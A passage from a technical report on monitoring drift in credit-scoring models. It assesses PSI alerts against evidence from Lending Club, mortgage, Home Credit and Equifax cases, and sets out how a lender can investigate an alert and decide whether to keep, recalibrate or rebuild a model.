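Borrowers who repay that quickly probably differ from the rest in how much they owe on their cards. All 12 PSIs were higher in 2018 than in 2017. Real drift would produce that pattern, but so would selection, because a smaller and less typical share of the 2018 loans had finished. A lender checking for drift in 2018 would have used all its new borrowers and might have found a much lower PSI.

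The default rate is just as uncertain. Solozobov uses the same public records and reports 63,539 loans for 2018, with a default rate of 25%. Both samples contain about 47,500 repaid loans, so nearly all of Solozobov's 7,200 extra loans are defaults. They were probably seriously late loans that Lending Club had not yet written off.

Including them would probably reverse the calibration result. With an average gap of 5.9 points, the average PD in Tiwari's test can't have been above about 21.6%. That may be too high for a default rate of 15.8%, but too low for 25%. So whether the model overpredicted or underpredicted depends on the definition of default, and a lender would respond very differently in each case.

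### A model left unchanged for ten years

Solozobov, who trained a model on 2008 loans and reversed some of the later outcomes, also measured how far the real data drifted without those reversals.

| Year | Loans | PSI of the score | PSI of the characteristics | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4,716 | 0.014 | 0.506 | 13% |
| 2010 | 11,536 | 0.052 | 1.001 | 13% |
| 2011 | 21,721 | 0.243 | 1.402 | 15% |
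| 2012 | 53,367 | 0.489 | 1.647 | 16% |
| 2013 | 134,807 | 1.029 | 1.890 | 16% |
| 2014 | 223,437 | 0.905 | 1.487 | 19% |
| 2015 | 376,905 | 0.615 | 1.436 | 20% |
| 2016 | 297,651 | 0.697 | 1.388 | 24% |
| 2017 | 177,325 | 0.817 | 1.683 | 27% |
| 2018 | 63,539 | 0.759 | 1.958 | 25% |

Solozobov uses an alert threshold of 0.25, described as an industry rule of 0.2 "raised for credit", but gives no reason for the increase. The characteristics exceed the threshold in all ten years, and the score exceeds it in the last seven. In 2009 the characteristics were at twice the threshold while the score had barely moved, so a lender that checked only characteristics would have received a red alert for a change that had almost no effect on the distribution of PDs.

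Solozobov combines four drift measures into a severity rating, which reaches its highest level, "critical", in 2011 and stays there, so it is not much help in deciding when to act. The PSI doesn't follow the default rate either. The score's PSI peaked in 2013, when 16% of borrowers defaulted, and was lower in 2017, when 27% did.

Solozobov reports no AUC or calibration for any of these years, so we can't tell whether any of the alerts coincided with a decline in model performance. Solozobov presents the exercise as a stress test, and few lenders would keep a model from 2008 for a decade. The reference sample was also small, with at most about 5,700 loans.

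### Ranking and calibration from 2013 to 2016

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* provides the missing accuracy figures for part of this period. It trains three types of model on Lending Club's 2013 loans and tests them on the 2016 loans. The default rate was 15.6% in 2013 and 23.3% in 2016.

Ranking ability was stable under the study's preset rule, which required the AUC to fall by less than 0.02. The study also trained new models on most of the 2016 loans and compared them with the 2013 models on the rest. The new models ranked borrowers only slightly better, so a lender that rebuilt its model in 2016 because of a drift alert would have gained little in ranking.

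The PDs were wrong, however. If the mix of borrowers had stayed the same, every borrower's odds of default would have had to rise by about 64% to produce the new default rate. Adding one constant to the log-odds of every PD removed most of the error, but the study chose that constant using the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known until later.

According to the paper, the data can't identify the cause. It could be a shift in risk, or it could come partly from unfinished loans, since a three-year loan from 2016 would not have reached the end of its term by 2018. When some outcomes were changed artificially to test the method's sensitivity, it responded only to the larger changes.

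The study's five checks do not include the PSI. Across all three studies, Lending Club's records therefore give this count:

| Comparison | Drift alert | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 with 2017 | None at 0.10 | No earlier AUC to compare | Unclear, because the model was tuned on 2017 |
| 2007–2016 with 2018 | One red, one amber | Unchanged | Worse, in a direction that depends on the definition of default |
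| 2008 with each year to 2018 | Red every year for characteristics, and in seven years for the score | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2013 with 2016 | No PSI | Stable | Worse |

Only the 2018 comparison includes both an alert and an accuracy figure. The drift behind that alert did not harm the model's ranking of borrowers, and the evidence that it harmed calibration is weak. One year of data from one lender is far too little to estimate how often alerts are right.

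### Updating a model when drift appears

Another way to judge drift statistics is to use them to decide when to update a model, then measure how the model performs. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, did this with 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, apparently the Lending Club records again. They tested yearly from 2010 to 2018.

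Their drift measure is the average of two numbers: the mean KS statistic across numeric characteristics and the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence across categorical ones. The rule then works as follows:

1. If drift is low, leave the model alone.
2. If drift is moderate, adjust the PDs, but only if calibration has become poor.
3. If drift is severe, retrain the model, and also adjust the PDs if calibration or the AUC has become poor.

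Compared with retraining every year, the chosen version of this rule cut costs by about 73%. Retraining counts as five cost units and adjusting the PDs as one, so nine yearly retrainings cost 45 units. A 73% saving leaves about 12, enough for two rounds of retraining and PD adjustment. Accuracy also varied less from year to year. The loss of ranking ability was modest, which fits the finding that models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers little better than models from 2013.

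The result probably overstates what a lender would achieve. Rahman and Tabassum set the drift thresholds from the values observed over the same nine years and compared 23 versions of the rule before choosing one, whereas a lender would have to set its thresholds without knowing the future. The rule also uses the AUC and calibration of the latest loans, so the saving can't be credited to the drift statistics alone, and a lender learns those two measures only after a delay. Averaging over characteristics also almost hides a large shift in one of them when 15 others have not moved.

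### A loan history that is probably simulated

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) reports PSI and AUC for loans from 2015 to 2024, with 2015 as the reference. It sets the alert threshold at a PSI of 0.25 but does not justify that value or describe the bins. By 2019 the PSI was 0.16 for income and 0.017 for the credit score, so neither had set off an alert, although both rose further in later years. KS tests between consecutive years found significant changes in most numeric characteristics. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 across the test years.

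The loans are probably not real, which weakens this apparent evidence that statistically significant drift can be harmless. John refers to "simulated recessionary conditions" in 2020 and 2021, says the dataset was built to mirror economic changes, and recommends testing the methods on real banking data.

Even with real loans, this comparison would not show how drift alerts relate to model accuracy. John retrained the model each year on all earlier loans, but the PSI still compared each year with 2015. By 2019 the model had been trained on four years of data, so a PSI against 2015 alone does not measure how much the new borrowers differed from its training data. A steady AUC under yearly retraining also doesn't show how well a model trained only on 2015 loans would have performed.

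### Mortgages and the financial crisis

US mortgage records go back much further than Lending Club's and include the 2008 financial crisis. Studies of these records deal mainly with model accuracy and help show what a loss of accuracy looks like in practice.

In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) followed 1.3 million mortgages from 1999 to 2025, using data from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from US lenders. The models predict prepayment, when a borrower pays off the loan early, rather than default. Xu retrained one model every January and left others unchanged after a particular year.

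A monitoring team has to decide which monthly changes in AUC matter. Xu simulated each month using its real loans, scores and number of prepayments, but used random draws to decide which loans prepaid, keeping the strength of the link between score and prepayment constant. For the model retrained every January, the simulated months reproduced an estimated 78% of the variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57–100%) and 70% from 2016 to 2025 (48–100%). For a model frozen in 2003, they reproduced 60% in the earlier period.

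So most of the movement in a monthly AUC can come from chance and from the mix of loans, even if the model still works as well as before. A change in the mix can also move the PSI, so an alert and a fall in the AUC can coincide without the model getting worse, which complicates any count of correct alerts. In Xu's simulations, where the mix of scores changed in cycles, the PSI at industry thresholds raised an alert in every run, although the link between score and prepayment stayed within tolerance.

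The overall level of prepayment was a bigger problem. Xu set a tolerance of about 10% in the odds. From 2016 to 2025, the evidence that prepayments were outside this tolerance exceeded the alarm threshold in 69 of 116 months for the retrained model and in 70 for a model frozen in 2015. The main test for a weaker link between score and prepayment raised no alarm for either model in those years, but a separate test for any change in the link detected a weakening in the frozen model in April 2018.

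Defaults rose far more in the financial crisis than at Lending Club. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, trained models on mortgages from the boom years and tested them on mortgages from the crisis, when the default rate was about seven times as high. Adding two public economic series to the model as ordinary inputs worsened its ranking. Using the same series to change how the model summarised each borrower's history raised the AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on data from Fannie Mae, another large buyer of mortgages, and by 0.006 to 0.013 on Freddie Mac data. Tan attributes the gain to better calibration between loans made in different years.

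A lender could not solve this by calculating the PSI for the economic series themselves. Every borrower in a given month has the same national unemployment rate, for example, so they all fall into one bin and the other bins are empty. The PSI is then infinite whether the economy is good or bad.

Credit scores seem to have kept ranking borrowers well through the crisis. *Credit Scores* (2024) tracks a conventional US credit score using data from the credit bureau Experian. The score's Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, was above 0.70 until early 2011, fell to about 0.69 and later recovered to 0.72. The corresponding AUCs are just over 0.85, about 0.845 and 0.86.

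But a model's ranking of borrowers can also deteriorate quickly. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2021) used more than five million Polish credit bureau records on customers of lending companies, covering October 2017 to May 2019. For most of its models, the Gini coefficient differed by only about 0.001 between the training data, the test data and another sample held back from training. It fell clearly for every model on loans from a later period, and the random forests, which had scored best on the test data, lost the most.

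### Home Credit and the pandemic

The consumer lender Home Credit ran a public competition in 2024 that rewarded models for staying accurate over time. The score is the average of the model's weekly Gini coefficients, minus half the standard deviation of the weekly values around their trend line. If the weekly values are falling, the score also drops by 88 times the average fall per week. A model whose Gini coefficient fell by 0.001 a week would therefore lose 0.088 from its score.

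The competition's score needs loan outcomes, so it can't replace an early check such as the PSI, but a lender could use it afterwards to judge whether its alerts had flagged the models that declined. Tan found that features learned from borrowers' histories, without the economic series, made the stability score worse in the competition's later weeks.

The pandemic is the hardest period to assess because payment relief changed both credit records and recorded defaults. A borrower whose payments were paused can appear up to date or several months behind, depending on how the pause was recorded. Neither record shows whether the borrower would have defaulted without relief.

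Reporting rules for paused loans can shift a characteristic such as recent missed payments, which raises the PSI. The same rules distort the default rate that a lender would use to check the alert. Tan repeated the mortgage test on loans from 2020 and 2021, and warned in advance that relief had distorted the outcomes. On Fannie Mae data, the gain from the economic series was only a quarter to a third of its size in the crisis. On Freddie Mac data, the method beat only one of the two comparison models. A lender can't tell whether an alert from 2020 was correct until it decides how to classify paused loans.

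### What one bank did with its results

Lenders' own records would be the best evidence, since only lenders know what each alert led to. Pruitt's account of PREMIER Bankcard compares 3.09 million accounts with 3.07 million from a later date, using ten bins that each held 10% of the first group. The published bin shares give a PSI of 0.013 and a KS statistic of 0.032.

This PSI is well within the bank's green range. However, the second and third bins each lost about a fifth of their share, about 126,500 fewer accounts than if nothing had changed. The PSI is also more than a thousand times the 5% significance threshold for samples of this size. Without default rates for those bins, we cannot tell whether the bank was right to ignore the change.

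The bank's rule was looser than the usual version. A PSI from 0.10 to 0.25 required no action, and only a value above 0.25 led to an investigation. The cut-offs came from a colleague's research, and the only support Pruitt records is the SAS programmer's comment that they "sound like what I usually hear".

Pruitt does not say how many alerts the bank had, how many led to a rebuild, or whether the model's accuracy had fallen in those cases. Changes in accuracy also can't be checked for the South African portfolios discussed earlier, because their data include bin counts but not defaults.

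A bank could calculate its own hit rate by matching each past alert with the model's AUC and calibration on the loans made in that period, once their outcomes are known. It would need many alerts to get a useful estimate. If five of ten alerts had been hits, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 81%.

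## Investigating an alert and deciding what to do

After an alert, a lender has to find out why the shares in the bins changed, estimate what the change means for defaults, and decide whether the model needs work. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because a software fault may explain the whole change.

The ten-bin portfolio of 2,000 borrowers is a good test case because the rules give different results for it. Its PSI of 0.025 is green under the fixed cut-offs, but a test against a reference sample of the same size gives a p-value of 0.3%. Suppose the lender uses the test and so has an alert. The PDs are the same fictional ones as before, and bin 1 is the riskiest.

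### Confirming the data and the calculation

The lender should first recalculate the PSI from the raw counts, using the same bin boundaries and reference sample as before. The lender should also check that the shares in each sample add up to 100%, because the PSI can look normal when they don't. In an appendix, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population that goes from 60% women and 40% men to 55% women and 35% men, so a tenth of the customers are missing. Those shares give a PSI of 0.011, and adding the missing men back gives 0.010, so both results look normal.

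The chi-square divergence, 0.0256 here, is a quick check on the PSI arithmetic. If the two differed greatly, the likely cause would be a nearly empty bin or a mistake in the formula.

Next, the lender can split the current sample by application date. A software fault usually starts on a single day, while a real change in applicants tends to build up over weeks. The lender can also check whether other models that use the same data have raised alerts. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance mentions shared data as one way for several models to go wrong at once.

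### Finding the bins behind the alert

The table splits the PSI and the change in the average PD by bin. Each bin's contribution to the PD change is its change in share multiplied by the difference between its PD and the old average of 5.75%. The total comes from unrounded figures.

| Bins | Change in share, in points | Part of the PSI | Effect on the average PD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | −2.0 | 18% | −0.29 |
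| 2 and 3 | −3.0 | 20% | −0.13 |
| 4 to 8 | −0.1 | 15% | −0.05 |
| 9 | +2.1 | 16% | −0.10 |
| 10 (safest) | +3.0 | 31% | −0.16 |
| Total | 0 | 100% | −0.72 |

Bins 1 and 10 account for about half of the PSI. Bin 10 contributes the most, but defaults change more because bin 1 shrank, since bin 1's PD is much further from the average.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. With 2,000 people in each sample, the difference between two shares of about 10% has a standard deviation of roughly 0.95 percentage points. Only the growth of bin 10, at about three standard deviations, is clear by itself. Bins 1 and 9 have moved by about two standard deviations, and the others by less.

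Ba suggests listing every bin that contributes more than twice the average, which is 20% of the total when there are ten bins. Only bin 10 exceeds that, so a lender that followed the rule would overlook bin 1. Ba's simulations also show that locating a shift takes more data than detecting one. The method picked out exactly the right categories in 61% of runs with 500 people in each sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000.

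The lender should read the direction of a change by comparing each category's shares in the two samples. Ba recommends reading it from the sign of each category's contribution, but when both samples contain sampling error, every contribution is zero or positive. In Ba's chatbot example, three categories shrank and all three have positive contributions.

### Finding the characteristics that moved the score

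The PSI of each characteristic shows which inputs have changed, but not how much each change moved the score. For a scorecard, the characteristic analysis index does this:

Index = Σ (c − r) × points

where c and r are a bin's current and reference shares, and the sum covers the bins of one characteristic. It gives the change in the average score due to that characteristic. Adding up the results for all the characteristics gives the change in the average total score.

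In Ketchbrook Analytics' farm-loan example, the index for industry is about 3, meaning that a change in the mix of industries raised last month's average applicant score by about three points. The guide's breakdown by industry is confusing, though. Poultry adds 11.8 points, while fruit subtracts 2.9 because fruit farms fell from 23.4% to 19% of loans. But fruit farms get only 65 points, below the average of 76, so having fewer of them raises the average score.

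First subtracting the average from each industry's points fixes this and leaves the total unchanged. Poultry then adds 2.5 points and fruit adds 0.5. The guide suggests that a marketing campaign or the season may explain the extra poultry loans.

The index can be zero when shifts within a characteristic offset each other, so a lender needs the PSI as well. Calculating the index also requires a points table, which most machine-learning models don't have. For those models, the Shapley framework of Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin divides a change in the predictions among the inputs.

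### Looking for the cause

Different causes leave different patterns in the bins.

| Cause | How it looks in the bins | Can it harm the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Another lender's marketing checks | Everyone's enquiry count rises by one, and other characteristics stay the same | Yes, while the extra enquiry costs points |
| The lender's own campaign | Several characteristics change together, in one channel or region | Yes, if the development sample had few such borrowers |
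| Stricter approval rules | Low score bands shrink among approved borrowers but not among applicants | Rarely |
| Looser approval rules | Low score bands grow among approved borrowers but not among applicants | Yes, because the model's PDs for people the lender used to reject are partly guesses |
| A changed field or data feed | Some bins empty or fill on a single day | Yes, until someone fixes it |

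Du Pisanie and colleagues consider the marketing checks harmless. In their simulated scorecard, 30% of customers have no recent enquiries, 25% have one, 20% two, 15% three, 5% four and 5% five or more. If everyone gains an enquiry, nobody is left in the first bin and the PSI is infinite. Given their relative default rates for each bin, the model's average PD would rise by about a fifth, for example from 10% to 12%, and the lender would turn down or overcharge good customers.

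The remedy is to exclude the marketing enquiries from the count and recalculate the PSI. If it returns to its old level, the lender has found the cause. If the check was a one-off and the characteristic covers only the last two months, the alert will also disappear on its own after two months.

A campaign could explain the whole ten-bin table. Suppose it brought in 400 of the 2,000 borrowers and the other 1,600 are spread evenly, 160 to a bin. The campaign borrowers must then number 0, 10, 10, 18, 20, 50, 50, 60, 82 and 100 from bin 1 to bin 10, and their average PD is 2.1%. Without them the PSI is zero. That would show that the campaign caused the shift, but the 2.1% still depends on points that the lender estimated from people who applied without a campaign.

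A stricter score cut-off fits the table less well. If the lender had only started rejecting more people at the bottom, the remaining bins would all have grown by the same percentage, but bins 6 to 10 grew by between 5% and 30%. Stricter rules that use information outside the model can still make the PDs inaccurate. For example, if staff now reject applicants with unstable jobs, those who remain in each bin are safer than their PDs imply.

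Pruitt's example of a change to a field is a lender that starts to collect household income as a range instead of an exact figure. Suppose the form offers ranges 10,000 wide and the system stores the midpoint. Every income below 10,000 is then recorded as 5,000. If the scorecard's lowest bins are 0–5,000 and 5,000–11,000, the one that doesn't include exactly 5,000 will be empty. Some borrowers get the wrong points, although nobody's income has changed.

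### A frozen date at Equifax

A data fault may have little effect on the score, as a case at Equifax shows. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024), the credit bureau changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. Some models then calculated date-dependent characteristics from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax began to investigate on 22 March and fully fixed the fault on 8 April. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a summary of the US consumer finance regulator's findings, says that Equifax had put "test code" into live use.

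*Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*, in National Mortgage Professional, quotes an unnamed industry source who said the affected characteristics included the number of enquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account. If the date is frozen, the enquiry count covers the wrong month.

The Washington Times (2022) quotes Equifax as saying that the error left most scores unchanged but moved just under 300,000 consumers' scores by 25 points or more. Some lenders rejected applicants because their scores were wrongly low. One big bank reported wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average swing of eight points, according to Senator Warren's office.

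The PSI of the score would almost certainly have missed this. If all of that bank's affected applicants had lost eight points on the earlier score scale, the PSI would be about 0.0006. With ten bins, each sample would need about 60,000 people for a PSI that small to be significant at the 5% level. A daily check of the PSI of the enquiry count would have been much more likely to detect the problem.

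The fault was in the calculation, and Equifax (2022) says the information in its credit reports was not affected. A lender can look for this kind of fault by recalculating a few characteristics from the raw reports of, say, 100 applicants and comparing the results with what the model received. Lenders could not rely on a prompt warning. National Mortgage Professional reported in late May that lenders had first heard about the problem a week earlier, about six weeks after the fix.

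### Estimating the effect on defaults

Once the data are sound, the lender can recalculate the average PD using the current bin shares. In the earlier ten-bin example, this lowers the average PD by an eighth, from 5.75% to 5.03%, and expected defaults from 115 to about 101, even though the PSI is far below 0.10.

If the reference sample also has 2,000 people, the 95% interval for the fall is about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, so there is clearly a fall, but its size is uncertain.

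This estimate assumes no risk shift, so that each band still defaults at its old rate. If default rates rose by 14% in every band, the total would be back at 115 and the PSI would still be 0.025. The estimate also assumes that the scores are calculated from correct data. If a data fault had given some borrowers too many points and the borrowers themselves had not changed, the model would predict 101 defaults but the lender should expect 115. An improvement in the average PD therefore deserves as much checking as a deterioration.

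### Checking early arrears

A lender can get some evidence of risk without waiting a year. After three months, it can count the loans that are already 30 days late and compare that count with the number it would expect from the same score bands in the development sample.

Suppose that in each band of the development sample, the share of loans in early arrears was 40% of the PD. The lender should expect about 40 of the 2,000 current loans to be in early arrears, or 46 if the score bands had kept their old shares. Without a risk shift or a fault in the scores, the chance of finding 60 or more is about 0.2%.

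If the lender finds 46 loans in early arrears, it has learned very little, because it would need about 15,000 loans for an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 2.3% from one of 2.0%. Even a full 12 months of defaults in a portfolio of 2,000 could not reliably distinguish 101 from 115, which would take more than 5,000 loans. Early arrears can warn a small lender of a large rise in risk, but they can't confirm an estimate of a modest one.

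### Keeping, recalibrating or rebuilding the model

For now, the lender with the ten-bin portfolio should probably keep the model, use the new average PD in its budget, and wait for outcomes. If it finds a data fault, it should repair the data rather than the model.

Ketchbrook Analytics is quicker to act, and its guide treats a significant chi-squared test as a reason to explore changes to the model, such as training it on more recent data or giving newer cases more weight. That seems premature when the only evidence is a change in the mix of loans, but it is reasonable to start preparing.

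Once the loans are a year old, the choice depends on how many borrowers defaulted and where they were in the score range:

| Defaults among the 2,000 | Likely meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 105, spread across the bands much as predicted | The difference from 101 is chance | Keep the model |
| 130, with about a third more than predicted in most bands | The ranking holds but the PDs are too low | Recalibrate |
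| 130, with all the extra defaults in bins 9 and 10 | The score no longer identifies safe borrowers | Look for a data fault, then rebuild |

Recalibrating adjusts the PDs without changing how borrowers are ranked. The simplest way is to multiply every borrower's odds of default by the same number. Raising the average PD to 6.5%, which is 130 defaults in 2,000, requires a multiplier of 1.34. The riskiest band's PD then goes from 20% to 25%, and the safest band's from 0.5% to 0.67%. With so few defaults, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.1 to 1.6, so the lender should expect to adjust it again.

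This method suits a risk shift that affects all borrowers about equally. It removed most of the error when the study described in the previous section applied 2013 models to Lending Club's 2016 loans. It can't help when the extra defaults are all in the two safest bands. Only about four of the 502 borrowers in those bands are expected to default, and a single multiplier large enough to correct their PDs would make the other bands' PDs far too high.

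Rebuilding the model needs much more data. The FDIC's usual minimum of 1,000 bad accounts would require almost 20,000 loans at a default rate of 5%, ten times as many as this portfolio has. A small lender may have to combine several years of loans, so the new sample would include some of the older data it wanted to replace.

For a rebuild, Ketchbrook Analytics recommends working with people who know the market to form a theory of what caused the shift, then creating new characteristics based on it. The lender then builds a competing scorecard and compares it with the old one on recent loans that weren't used to build either. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* advises weighing a characteristic's stability against its predictive power before removing it. An unstable characteristic with a high Information Value may be worth keeping if the lender understands why its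 distribution shifts.

If a new group of borrowers is growing quickly, waiting a year may cost too much. The lender can put a temporary limit on top of the model, such as a smaller maximum loan for that group, until it has outcomes for those loans. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls such additions overlays.

### Recording the decision

For every period, Ba recommends logging the p-value, the size of the shift with its confidence interval, each bin's contribution, and the PSI scaled for sample size. A lender also needs to record the bin boundaries, the reference sample, the cause it settled on, any causes it ruled out, and who made the decision.

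The most useful entry in the case record is a forecast of defaults made before anyone knows the outcome. For the ten-bin portfolio, the lender could forecast about 101 defaults within 12 months and record that 82 to 119 would be consistent with the model. If the total is outside that range, the lender reopens the case. The lender can also compare past forecasts with results to see how often its alerts mattered.

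### A monitoring plan

Each drift statistic needs a partner that uses repayment data:

| Drift statistic | What it can miss | Check on outcomes | Available after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI of the score | Default rates that rise in every band | Calibration: defaults in each band against its PD | 12 months |
| KS statistic, with its sign | A score that no longer separates good borrowers from bad | Ranking ability: the AUC or the separation KS | 12 months |
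| PSI of each characteristic | A bin whose borrowers have become riskier | Early arrears in each bin against the development sample | 3 months |
| Average PD | PDs that are all too low or too high | Total early arrears against the expected number | 3 months |

The ranking check gives small lenders only weak evidence. With 100 defaults among 2,000 loans, an AUC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.81. A real fall of 0.02, the limit that the Lending Club study set for a stable ranking, would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

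Checking more often also produces more false alarms. Ba calculates that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly, has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent, compared with 46% for a monthly test. Ba suggests that methods that add up small deviations over time would suit gradual drift better, but does not develop one.

Ketchbrook Analytics adds a slower check, which is to recalculate the Information Value of every characteristic as new outcomes arrive, including those the lender tested during development but left out. A characteristic that was too weak to include five years ago may now be one of the best predictors, but the current model's drift statistics would not show this.
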